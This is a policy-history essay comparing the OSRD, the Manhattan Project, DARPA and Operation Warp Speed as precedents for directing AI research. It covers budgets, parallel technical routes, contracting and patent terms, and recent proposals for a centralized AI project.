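# What the OSRD, the Manhattan Project, DARPA and Operation Warp Speed show about steering AI research

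## The four programs and the question of who directs AI research

AI systems do a growing share of research. They write and run code, search the literature, analyze data and, in some fields, propose the next experiment. Computing power used for one problem is unavailable for another, so somebody has to decide what the systems work on. The companies that build the systems and the customers who pay to use them make much of that choice, but governments want a part in it too. The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy program to speed up science with AI, drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project at its launch in 2025, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. A year later, the program's director rejected reports that his office diverts other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

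People who argue about the direction of AI research often cite four American programs as precedents. All four directed researchers toward goals that others had chosen. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ran civilian research for the military in the Second World War, and the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded high-risk military technology since the Cold War, and Operation Warp Speed paid for COVID-19 vaccines.

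It is often hard to tell what people who make such comparisons are recommending. Gross and Sampat (2022), two economists who study the OSRD, complain in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that writers who invoke the wartime model often leave it unclear which of its features they mean. "A Manhattan Project for AI" could mean a very large budget, military command, secrecy, or just a deadline, and a person could easily favor one of these and oppose the rest.

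### Five terms

*Mission-oriented research* is research that somebody funds and organizes to reach a stated goal, rather than to pursue the researchers' own questions. The wartime search for a malaria drug is an example. Japan's seizure of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all of America's supply of quinine, the standard treatment, and the OSRD backed the testing of more than 14,000 compounds in animals to find a substitute.

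*Research capacity* means the people, money, instruments and, for AI, models and computing power that an organizer can put to work on research. In the summer of 1940 the committee that became the OSRD took an inventory of research capacity by surveying American universities' laboratories, staff and work under way. Insiders called the resulting list "the Bible".

*Steering* means deciding which problems get research capacity, and in what order. Vannevar Bush, who led the OSRD, put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready during the war.

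An *automated researcher* is an AI system that carries out research tasks with little or no human help. Imagine a system that receives a question about battery materials, writes a simulation, runs it, notices that the result looks wrong, fixes the code and reports an answer, all without anybody stepping in. (How close existing systems come to this is a matter for measurement, and people dispute the measurements.)

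*Differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, a funder might give computing power to vaccine design and outbreak detection first, and delay or refuse it for tools that make viruses easier to engineer. None of the four programs adopted this rule. They steered research toward what a customer needed, and the customer was usually the military. Warp Speed produced a protective technology, but it did so in response to a pandemic, and nobody had to hold back a dangerous rival technology.

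### The programs side by side

The OSRD began in June 1940 as the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), eight people under Bush, an engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington. President Roosevelt approved it while the United States was still at peace. A year later he expanded it into the OSRD, with a medical branch and more money for development. At its first meeting, the committee had decided to contract research out instead of doing it in-house. Gross and Sampat call this radical for its time because the federal government then funded little outside research except in agriculture. The OSRD itself peaked at about 1,500 people, while one contractor, MIT's radar laboratory, employed about 4,000.

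"Manhattan Project" has two meanings, which affects budget comparisons. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, uses the name only for the three years of major government commitment that began in September 1942, when Brigadier General Leslie Groves took charge. Other writers use it for the entire American effort, which took six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb.

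Unlike the other three programs, DARPA has an open-ended mission, which it describes as "to create and prevent technological surprise". The US government created the agency in response to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite. Its program managers, experts hired for a few years, define its programs, and outside teams do the research.

The Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Defense (DOD) ran Operation Warp Speed together. They made agreements with six vaccine companies, and regulators authorized the first two vaccines in December 2020, about seven months after the work began. The program's official record includes *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

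In the table, "customer" means whoever was going to use the results.

| | OSRD | Manhattan Project | DARPA | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1940 (as the NDRC) to 1946, its last full year of spending | 1942 to 1945; the wider bomb program began in 1939 | Late 1950s to the present | Spring 2020 to December 2021 |
| Goal | Weapons, instruments and medical treatments for the war, in dozens of fields | An atomic bomb before the war ended | Creating and preventing technological surprise | COVID-19 vaccines for the whole US population |
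| Customer | The Army and Navy, and Allied governments | The US military | The US armed forces | The federal government, buying for the public |
| Budget | Over $536 million in total | $1.83 billion to August 1945, for the whole bomb program | $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026; the request for 2027 is $5.039 billion | At least $29.8 billion committed by September 30, 2021 |
| Who did the work | Universities and firms under contract | Industrial contractors and laboratories under Army direction, about 125,000 people at the peak | Teams from universities, firms and government | Six vaccine companies and their suppliers |
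| End | Dissolved after the war; several agencies inherited its fields | The Atomic Energy Commission took charge of nuclear research after the war | Continues as a standing agency | Dissolved on December 31, 2021; HHS took over its duties |

The four sums in the budget row measure different things. Gross and Sampat put the OSRD's total at over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, and Ord puts the bomb program at about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, so the bomb cost more than three times as much as everything the OSRD did. But about two thirds of the bomb money went into building plants, and Ord estimates that all of the scientific work came to only 8 percent, or roughly $150 million at the time. The Manhattan Project is therefore weak evidence of what a huge research budget can do. The OSRD spent much more on research, though this comparison is rough because its total also includes development and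 some trial production.

The Warp Speed figure has a similar problem, and it also depends heavily on the cutoff date. According to GAO's *The Funding*, the two departments had committed about $13 billion to the six companies by the end of 2020, when two vaccines already had authorization, and at least $20 billion to the whole vaccine effort by mid-March 2021. The $29.8 billion in the table is from September 2021. Part of that money bought doses, and by October 2021 the government had contracts for 1.7 billion of them. The cost of getting a vaccine was much closer to $13 billion, and even that figure includes manufacturing and early purchases.

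### How the bomb passed from the OSRD to the Army

The two wartime columns of the table overlap, because the bomb was an OSRD project before it was an Army project.

Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium in 1939 after the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged him to act. Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, led the committee, which the NDRC absorbed in June 1940. The NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use, so they asked a group of physicists who were not deeply involved in the subject. The group recommended a much stronger effort and warned that useful results would probably take years. Briggs tripled his spending request, but the program still cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

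In October 1941 Bush took the matter to Roosevelt, who told him to proceed. The OSRD then divided the work among three universities. Columbia worked on separating the rare isotope uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion and in centrifuges, Berkeley on doing so with electromagnets, and Chicago on chain reactions and plutonium. By May 1942 five methods of making bomb material were still under consideration, and the scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five before anybody knew which would work. Bush and his deputy James Conant sent the proposal to Roosevelt and suggested that the Army build the plants.

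For some months the Army handled construction while the OSRD continued its research. In December 1942 the OSRD's Chicago group produced the first controlled chain reaction. On May 1, 1943, the OSRD transferred its atomic work to the Army Corps of Engineers. By then it had signed more than 100 fission research contracts, worth $19 million, with nearly 50 contractors. That was less than the $28 million it had spent on radar, and about one percent of the bomb's total cost. Several OSRD staff members moved to the Army project, and Groves turned the research groups into what one historian called "an engineering and production effort". Bush and Conant stayed on as advisers and watched the first test in July 1945.

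How much credit the OSRD deserves for this is open to dispute. Gross and Sampat present the bomb as the culmination of years of OSRD work, which the Army received once the basic science was in place. Ord says a badly run committee with few resources held the American program back for three years. Britain sent a report with its latest results, but Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. The major commitment came only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British program, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Ord also describes implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb, as an exceptionally hard technical problem. It was far from solved in May 1943, so the handover did not cleanly separate the science from the engineering. Both accounts can be factually right, but they suggest different lessons for anyone who wants to copy the OSRD, since on Ord's account the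 fission program sped up because outsiders went around the man running it.

Either way, nobody can count the bomb twice, once as evidence for the OSRD's contracts and once as evidence for the Army's single-minded command.

### Four cases, and not independent ones

The links between the programs continued after the war. Gross and Sampat (2022) note in *Crisis Innovation* that the government explicitly modeled Warp Speed on the Manhattan Project. DARPA counts early investments in mRNA vaccine technology among its achievements, and the first two vaccines that regulators authorized under Warp Speed were mRNA vaccines. DARPA is also part of the Defense Department, which eventually took over the OSRD's weapons research. The four programs look more like parts of one American tradition, with later organizers borrowing from earlier ones, than like separate tests of mission-oriented research.

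Four cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. They are also programs that people remember, and people tend to remember the ones that worked. The atomic bomb is a partial exception, because Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also tried to build one during the war. Ord treats these attempts as something like a natural experiment for comparing which obstacles stopped which countries. He still warns against expecting new technologies to follow the same course, since they may arrive without a world war and through companies instead of national programs.

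DARPA is hard to judge for a different reason. The success or failure of a crash program is obvious, but DARPA is a standing agency with a changing portfolio, so judging it requires knowing how many of its programs failed. The famous successes listed on its website do not show that. The histories of the OSRD have their own slant. Gross and Sampat point out that much of the evidence comes from the people who ran it, some of whom had policy agendas when they wrote.

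### What people draw from the programs

Advocates have drawn at least four proposals from these programs. The first, based on the Manhattan Project, is to concentrate on one goal, with enough money to fund several technical approaches at once rather than wait to see which is best. The second, based on the OSRD, is to have a central body set priorities across many problems and leave the work to contractors. Gross and Sampat prefer this reading of the war, and describe the OSRD as many moonshots at the same time, under common management. The third comes from admirers of DARPA, who want a much smaller role for the center. They would hire good program managers, give them money and leave them alone. The fourth, based on Warp Speed, is for the government to buy the result in advance more than direct the research. The government promises to pay for a product that does not exist yet and helps build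 the factories before the product has passed its tests.

These proposals conflict. A body that ranks every project by its contribution to a single goal has little need for independent program managers, and a buyer who pays for results does not need to choose the method.

The economists David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin argued in 2010 that the Manhattan Project is a poor model for climate research, because it had a single technological goal and a single government customer, while climate technology has to suit countless users with different needs, many of them private firms. Gross and Sampat largely agree. They think the OSRD, which had many goals and several customers, is a better model for such problems, though it too differs from the modern case, in which private firms are major buyers. The objection is also relevant to AI, whose users are at least as varied.

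Bush himself had warned earlier, in his 1945 report to the President, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, that wartime methods should be carried into peacetime only with caution. He argued that the government should fund basic research under the guidance of scientists. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted politicians and ordinary citizens to have a say in the research agenda. He also wanted more applied work and a wider distribution of the money. To head off Kilgore's legislation, Bush and other advisers had drafted the letter in which Roosevelt asked for the report. The dispute over who should direct research is therefore about as old as large-scale government research in the United States, and the first people to draw lessons from the OSRD already disagreed about what those lessons were.

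The two sides disagree on several questions that evidence can at least partly settle. One is whether central direction produced the speed, or whether the programs were fast because the basic science was ready and money was no obstacle. Another is whether the results stayed with the chosen goal or spread to unplanned uses, good and bad. A third is what secrecy protected and what harm it did, and a fourth is whether anybody outside a program could change its course or stop it. The last is whether any of this applies to automated researchers. The OSRD had to persuade firms to take their best people off their own projects, and several refused to sign until it changed its patent terms. A company that owns an AI system also has projects of its own to give up, even though the system does not.

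## The case for concentrating on one goal, from the Manhattan Project

Some research is worth very little until all of it is finished. In 1942, an unfinished atomic bomb was of no use to the US Army, and American leaders feared that Germany would build a working one first. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI think advanced AI is the same kind of problem. They want to organize the work the same way, under one authority with one goal and first claim on scarce resources.

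The argument is that separate organizations protect their own projects, so none will give its best people to a rival whose method looks more promising. A single authority can move people and materials to wherever they help most, fund several methods at once, and judge them by the same test. It can also decide to build an enormous plant on incomplete evidence. A company that guesses wrong may go bankrupt, and a committee of equals may never agree to try, but an authority with a national budget and a deadline can afford to waste money to save time.

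### How the project worked from September 1942

According to Ord, the project got an AA-1 priority rating the month Groves took charge, though other writers give the rating as AAA. Priority ratings determined whose orders factories filled first, so in a war economy a good rating could matter as much as a large budget. Spending also grew, from $15 million over three years of minor government support to more than 100 times that over the next three.

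Most of the effort went into obtaining material for the bomb. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers had to separate the two by their tiny difference in mass. The alternative was plutonium, an element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Separating plutonium from uranium is much easier because they differ chemically, but in 1942 plutonium had been discovered in the laboratory less than two years earlier.

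The project pursued both materials, and it tried several ways of separating uranium. These were *parallel routes*, meaning several technical approaches to the same goal, funded at the same time:

- **Gaseous diffusion** pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. This method did most of the separation. Building the plant accounted for 89 percent of its cost.
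- **Electromagnetic separation** bends a beam of uranium with magnets, so that the lighter atoms land in a different place. It was the easiest method to get working, because it adapted an existing instrument, the mass spectrometer. It was also the most expensive for a given amount of purification.
- **Thermal diffusion** uses a temperature difference and cannot produce weapons-grade uranium. The Americans took it up only late in the war, when they realized that the methods were efficient at different stages of enrichment and could run one after another.
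- **Centrifuges** spin the gas to separate it. The Americans ran into practical trouble and gave up on them.

Giving up on centrifuges was a mistake, at least in hindsight. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work with fairly minor innovations, and they were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord attributes the failure to the wartime teams settling on a basic design too early and then only adjusting its details. Even a program with enough money to fund nearly everything dropped the best method, and it could still succeed only because it had kept the others.

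Groves's contractors also built plants before anybody knew that the processes would work, a practice called *at-risk production*. The earlier proposal for five pilot plants had already accepted this risk. Nobody had separated uranium isotopes or plutonium on an industrial scale, so the contractors could fully test each process only by building the plant and running it.

Physicists were surprised to find that reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity, plutonium-240, that sets off the chain reaction too early. The simple bomb design, which fires one piece of material into another down a gun barrel, was too slow to prevent this. They then had to rely on implosion, the much harder technique of crushing a ball of plutonium inward with explosives, which they had fortunately already considered. Ord suspects that they might have abandoned plutonium if they had foreseen the problem earlier, in which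 case not knowing about it helped the project.

The first uranium bomb and the first plutonium bomb were ready within three days of each other, even though the two programs had faced completely different difficulties. Ord thinks the close timing probably reflects strict timetabling and a willingness to pay for it.

### What the money bought

The table gives Ord's breakdown of the costs. The underlying accounts run to December 1945, a few months past the end of the war.

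| Expense | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mostly uranium-235) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Air Force bombers and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

The uranium process cost about three times as much as the plutonium process and produced fewer bombs. With hindsight, Groves could have saved roughly $1.1 billion of the program's $1.83 billion by not building Oak Ridge. But the plutonium bomb depended on implosion, and nobody could promise him that implosion would work in time, so Oak Ridge was insurance.

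The project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, or about one in five hundred working Americans. Bad working conditions drove many people away, and about 500,000 worked on the project at some point. The whole program cost as much as nine days of the war, and the United States spent almost three times as much on clothing for its forces. The physicist Niels Bohr therefore exaggerated when he learned of the project's scale and remarked that the Americans had turned the whole country into a factory. His remark opens *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series about AI.

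Money could not buy everything the project needed. Ord distinguishes "grind", the steady progress that comes from money and less skilled labor, from "insight", the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make. The supply of such people was nearly fixed during the war, so physicists who went to Los Alamos were unavailable to other wartime laboratories that needed them, such as those working on radar.

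### Proposals to do it again

The most official proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 commissioners approved the report, and its first key recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work.

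The Commission recommended two measures. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and would fund those contracts. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders and the modern counterpart of the rating Groves had. The Commission borrowed the idea of a single goal and the priority rating from the Manhattan Project, but neither measure puts one person in command, as Groves was. The recommendation does not ask the companies to merge. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the report contained no specific funding plan.

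Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that some kind of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He calls his main claim descriptive, but he also calls the project the only sane option, so it is fair to read him as an advocate.

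Aschenbrenner has several reasons for favoring a merged project. He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and he doesn't want a chief executive or a nonprofit board in sole command of it. He also thinks that startups cannot keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. On safety, he argues that competing companies have trouble slowing down because whoever pauses falls behind. A merged project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to slow down, for example by delaying a training run for three months while researchers investigate an ambiguous test result. So he favors concentration partly because it would make slowing down possible, which was not its purpose in 1942.

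His version is looser than the name suggests. He does not think it requires literal nationalization, and he compares it with the Defense Department's relationship to Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He would keep Congress informed, which Groves did not do, and suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but argues that the alternatives are worse.

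Other advocates rely mostly on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) argues more cautiously, citing a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from a determined state without government help. If so, the government would provide protection that the companies cannot simply buy.

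Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants concentration but considers a state-run Manhattan Project very unlikely. Buying out the companies at market prices would cost trillions, expropriation would provoke fierce legal and political resistance, and the US government has had little practice at running such projects for decades. He proposes a partnership of the United States, allied democracies and the companies. His preferred analogy is the Joint Strike Fighter, the F-35 program, in which allies share the costs and get access according to their contributions. (He concedes that the program is notorious for delays and overruns.)

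Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot in which members would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, build a computing cluster in the United States and train one leading model on it. If that went well, they would build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. At that stage, chipmakers might sell their best chips to the partnership first, or to no one else. The US government would probably make the final decisions, but allies and companies could object or leave.

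Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven criteria. The national project comes first only on security. It comes last on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, because rivals would fear it and a single government could abuse it. The allied project comes first on five criteria and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to a debate, but they separate the case for one large project from the case for putting it under one government's command, which the Manhattan analogy combines.

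The Genesis Mission, which has already been compared to the Manhattan Project, is much less concentrated. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts federal commitments at more than $5 billion, but the first year's awards went to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). More than 15 federal agencies take part, according to NASA. The mission also depends on computers that the government does not own. Its director, Darío Gil, wants to use the largest technology companies' AI supercomputers, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports.

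In a November 2026 article for Townhall, Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, urged the President to give the mission a single goal, curing cancer before the end of his term. The leading developers had already agreed, in a first White House accord, to admit outside evaluators. Thayer wants a second accord in which each developer would commit at least 75 percent of its computing power to businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans instead of using it to build better AI systems. The evaluators would check compliance. Thayer's model is the Apollo program, and he never mentions the Manhattan Project, but like those who want to follow that project's example, he believes the country should pick a goal and direct scarce resources to it.

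Of Thayer's two proposals, only the cancer goal fully steers research. The 75 percent rule limits what developers do for themselves but leaves the choice of problems to whoever pays for the computing, so a company could comply by selling most of it to advertisers. Thayer also cites an estimate that developers spend less than 40 percent of their computing power on running their systems, and he describes the rest as part of a race toward AI that improves itself. That description is too broad, because the rest would also cover training the ordinary models that customers use, including any that might help with cancer.

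### What a state project would add if money is not the shortage

Advocates often mention the Manhattan Project to suggest how much a country should be willing to spend. At its peak in 1944, the bomb program took about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, applied that share to the modern economy. Their result implies a GDP of about $30.5 trillion:

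0.004 × $30.5 trillion = $122 billion a year

GDP has changed since the July 2025 estimate, but each extra trillion dollars of GDP adds only $4 billion to that estimate. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is almost six times the estimate. Even the entire bomb program, which cost about 0.75 percent of one year's GDP over six and a half years, would come to only about $230 billion on the same basis.

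The comparison is rough because the companies' figure includes warehouses, ordinary cloud services and buildings abroad, but even a fifth of it would exceed $122 billion. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* had already pointed out that a single private data-center venture, Stargate, had yearly commitments roughly on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A federal AI program on that scale would be smaller than what the industry already does.

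Berg and Ho imagine a government project that spends the Apollo program's peak share of GDP, twice the Manhattan Project's, or $244 billion a year for three years. They subtract a fifth for costs other than hardware and assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. Running all the chips together for 100 days at 40 percent of their capacity would then allow a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, nearly 6,000 times their estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

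Their imagined project would spend $732 billion over three years. The four companies planned almost that much for 2026 alone. The money in the scenario has more or less arrived, then, but it is spread over several owners with many uses for it. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the project four to five times the computing power of the largest existing one, and would bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. (They are careful to say that they neither recommend nor predict this.)

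The government could also help supply electricity. A single site for their training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. The government could use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, to put the project's orders for generating equipment ahead of all others. But priority would not remove every delay, because researchers have to run smaller experiments before they risk a very large training run, and those experiments take time regardless of who owns the chips.

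Giving one project first call on resources would also disrupt the economy more than it did in 1944. Groves could take priority with little effect on most of the economy because his project was small compared with the war. The capital spending that an AI project would draw on is about 2.4 percent of GDP, and much of it serves paying customers, who would have to wait. People might also leave, since Belfield expects state-level security, with intrusive vetting and windowless offices, to hurt recruitment and slow research.

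A merger would also affect the parallel routes. Companies now try different approaches because they are rivals, but they duplicate much of each other's work. A merged laboratory could fund different approaches on purpose, as Groves did, and avoid the duplication. But its managers would decide which approaches to drop, and good managers under pressure can drop the wrong one, as happened with the centrifuge.

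Concentration makes most sense when one expensive step stands between a country and the result. For the bomb, that step was making the fissile material. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, considers what the equivalent would be for AI. Clever software built around a model is a poor candidate, because a few engineers can produce it in months. The chips and the giant cluster needed to train the model are a better one, and American export controls suggest that the government already thinks so. Unlike the Oak Ridge plant, however, a finished model can be stolen, because a spy can copy its weights. The case for an AI project therefore depends heavily on security, and it is weaker if the government can secure private laboratories without merging them.

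The remaining thing a state project could contribute is the goal. The companies already have the money and most of the people, but they use them for whatever they think best, and a state project could direct them to work on something else. It would need a goal as definite as Groves's, whose bombs would either explode or not. The Commission defines AGI as AI "as good as or better than human capabilities" across all cognitive domains, and in the same sentence as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are different goals, possibly years apart, and a director with first call on the country's chips would need to know which one to pursue. Curing cancer has a similar problem as a goal, because cancer is many diseases, and curing one would leave the others.

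## The case for central priorities and contracted work, from the OSRD

Some goals, such as curing cancer or winning the Second World War, consist of many separate problems. In the war, the military needed to detect submarines, shoot down aircraft, keep its radios working and stop soldiers from dying of infections, and no single plant or laboratory could have done all of that.

Gross and Sampat argue that a modern crisis often looks more like that list than like the atomic bomb. Their main example is COVID-19, which called for drugs, tests, safer ways of organizing hospital wards and models of how the disease spread, as well as vaccines. The US government concentrated on vaccines and succeeded, but no single body managed research on the other problems. Gross and Sampat think an organization like the OSRD could have found and filled the gaps. Nobody can test that claim, and they concede that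 the politics of 2020 might have made such a body hard to run.

They divide the OSRD's work into six functions: organization, priority-setting, choice of researchers, incentives, coordination and transfer to use.

### From an idea to a contract

The OSRD's weapons branch, which kept the name NDRC, started with five divisions and had 18 by the end of 1942, each split into sections for particular problems. Civilian scientists ran it at every level, though many had never managed applied research before. Bush had direct access to the President. Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in the third, and Gross and Sampat call the budget effectively unrestricted. Skilled people and materials were much scarcer than money, so setting priorities mostly meant deciding who got them.

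A proposal usually began in a section, with an idea from the section's own scientists, the armed services or an Allied government. The section's members turned the idea into a plan that named possible contractors and estimated the cost and duration. The committee voted on these plans at its weekly meeting and sent them to Bush, who made the final decision. A review could take less than a week, and Bush could approve an urgent request on the spot.

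Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programs had started at the bottom, where specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. So the center's main job was to compare and approve ideas. Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war, which favored applied work. Conant thought basic research should be done before a crisis.

In the medical branch, the Committee on Medical Research (CMR), laboratories instead sent in proposals, and more than 30 expert committees of the National Research Council gave each one a letter grade. The CMR usually followed the grades. Peer review is now routine, but nobody had used it on that scale in medicine before.

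The NDRC chose contractors for speed and quality more than for cost. It preferred institutions that already had the staff and equipment, and it could identify such institutions from its survey of universities. Contractors nearly always started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract.

### Contracts and patents

The OSRD used a simple standard contract, in which the contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report its findings by a certain date. Irvin Stewart, the OSRD's executive secretary, explained that the committee described the objective in general terms and deliberately left the method to the contractor, an approach Bush called "giving a man his head".

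Under these terms the government paid for research rather than a finished product, so it bore the risk of failure. It limited that risk with short contracts, often about six months, and an informal understanding that it would extend them if the work went well. The OSRD also reimbursed overhead, at rates of 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for firms, as Gross and Sampat (2021) report in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*. The OSRD was asking institutions to lend their best people and did not want them to lose money by agreeing.

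Patents were harder to settle. Under the NDRC's first patent clause, the government alone decided who would own an invention. The principle was that the public should own what it had paid for, but several companies refused to sign. They had spent years and large sums building their expertise, and a government contract might pay for only a small adaptation of something they had already invented. The clause allowed the government to bar a company from using its own invention and license it to a competitor.

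After long negotiations, the NDRC wrote a second clause, the "long form", which gave the contractor the first right to a patent and the government a free, permanent license for military and defense purposes. The NDRC had wanted the license to cover every government use but failed to get it. It kept the original clause, the "short form", for contracts in which the government supplied much of the equipment and staff, such as those for the big university laboratories working on radar, rockets and submarine detection. Medical contracts also used the short form, since doctors and medical researchers already disapproved of patenting.

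Two clauses let the OSRD treat a company with decades of its own research differently from a laboratory the government had created. The first fission contracts used the long form. But when a bomb began to look possible, Roosevelt told Bush to secure ownership for the government, and every contractor agreed to switch to the short form retroactively.

### Coordination and transfer to use

Army and Navy liaison officers worked with each division, passing on information and arranging field tests. The CMR brought its researchers together, circulated progress reports and identified projects to speed up or end. The OSRD also exchanged research with Britain. In the fall of 1940, a British mission led by Sir Henry Tizard brought over the cavity magnetron, a compact source of powerful microwaves, which became the basis of the American radar program.

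Bush set up an office to find manufacturers for trial batches, which ranged from a single radar set to thousands of rockets. The first field tests often went badly. Military testers misused the devices or drew the wrong conclusions from the results, so the OSRD began sending scientists along with the equipment. The scientists kept commanders from giving up on a new device after one bad day or using it for jobs it could not do.

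### Radar, penicillin and malaria

The OSRD organized its programs in very different ways.

**Radar** work went to one laboratory, at MIT. It began in November 1940 with about 20 scientists, months before the contract was final. By January they were testing sets on MIT roofs, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. The basic science was already well known, so the researchers could build a set, try it and improve it. Radar components had to work together, so the people designing them had to work together too. When somebody later suggested splitting the laboratory among several universities, the NDRC refused because it thought this would make the work less efficient and cause problems with security and coordination.

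The laboratory's leaders had expected to hand finished designs to manufacturers, but that was not enough. Companies sent engineers to MIT to learn about the devices, and MIT's researchers followed their designs into the factories. By 1945 the armed services had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, over five times what the OSRD spent on all its research.

Howard Florey of Oxford University came to the United States in 1941 because British firms could not make enough **penicillin** for tests on people. The CMR supported attempts to synthesize the drug chemically and to grow more of it from mold. For synthesis, it recruited nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Many of the firms' contracts provided no money because they were meant to settle patent rights and get companies to share information.

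Growing penicillin from mold proved the more successful method. In 1942 firms were making about 40 million units a month, enough to treat roughly 40 patients. In June 1945 they made nearly 650 billion, enough for about 650,000 patients. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1. The OSRD deserves only part of the credit. The CMR persuaded reluctant companies to take part and organized the clinical tests, but the companies paid for their own early work, and another agency, the War Production Board, led the effort to build the large plants.

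The program to synthesize penicillin never produced a usable method during the war, though it contributed to later drugs. It may also have slowed fermentation, since a company might hesitate to build a plant that synthesis could soon make obsolete. Gross and Sampat still defend this sort of duplication in a crisis, because spending too much on research usually does less harm than spending too little. The penicillin case suggests that parallel routes work less well when private companies have to invest their own money in one of them.

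General Douglas MacArthur complained that for every division facing the enemy, he had to count on a second in the hospital with malaria and a third recovering from it. Research on the disease involved more than 100 firms and institutions. Chemists could make and test possible drugs almost anywhere, so the CMR spread out the work and concentrated on tracking the results. Of about 14,000 compounds, only 80 went on from animal tests to tests in people.

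The troops ended up using atabrine, a German drug sold in the United States before the war. Soldiers disliked it because of side effects such as discoloration and stomach trouble. Nobody knew whether these came from the drug itself or from the way American companies made it. The CMR funded research on atabrine alongside the search for new drugs, and by 1943 researchers had found it to be safe and effective. MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to take it, and malaria cases fell sharply in 1944. The search for new drugs also produced chloroquine, which became a very important treatment only after the war.

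The larger search was a reasonable precaution, because atabrine might have failed. The malaria program cost about $5.5 million, around 1 percent of the OSRD's total spending. But the work that helped during the war was a careful study of an existing drug. A company looking for a new product has little reason to pay for that kind of study, which is a fairly good argument for having a central body that can.

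### What the arrangement cost

Choosing the best-equipped institutions concentrated the money. MIT received 23 percent of the OSRD's research spending and the California Institute of Technology 17 percent. Ten states, counting the District of Columbia as one, received 94 percent of the money for weapons contracts and 89 percent of the money for medical ones. The NDRC's leaders expected criticism for this but decided that performance mattered more. (The money also had long-run effects on where American technology companies grew.)

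The OSRD also took scientists away from other research, which had to wait. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, its projects involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. Gross and Sampat list the damage to neglected fields among the questions economists have yet to answer.

Disputes over territory continued under central management. The Naval Research Laboratory saw the NDRC as a competitor, and Bush got around it by winning support in other Navy offices. Two OSRD divisions had competing claims to gun-aiming radar. Bush settled one dispute between divisions by decree, and another ended in a joint project. The services also kept replacing their liaison officers, so the scientists had to start over with new people.

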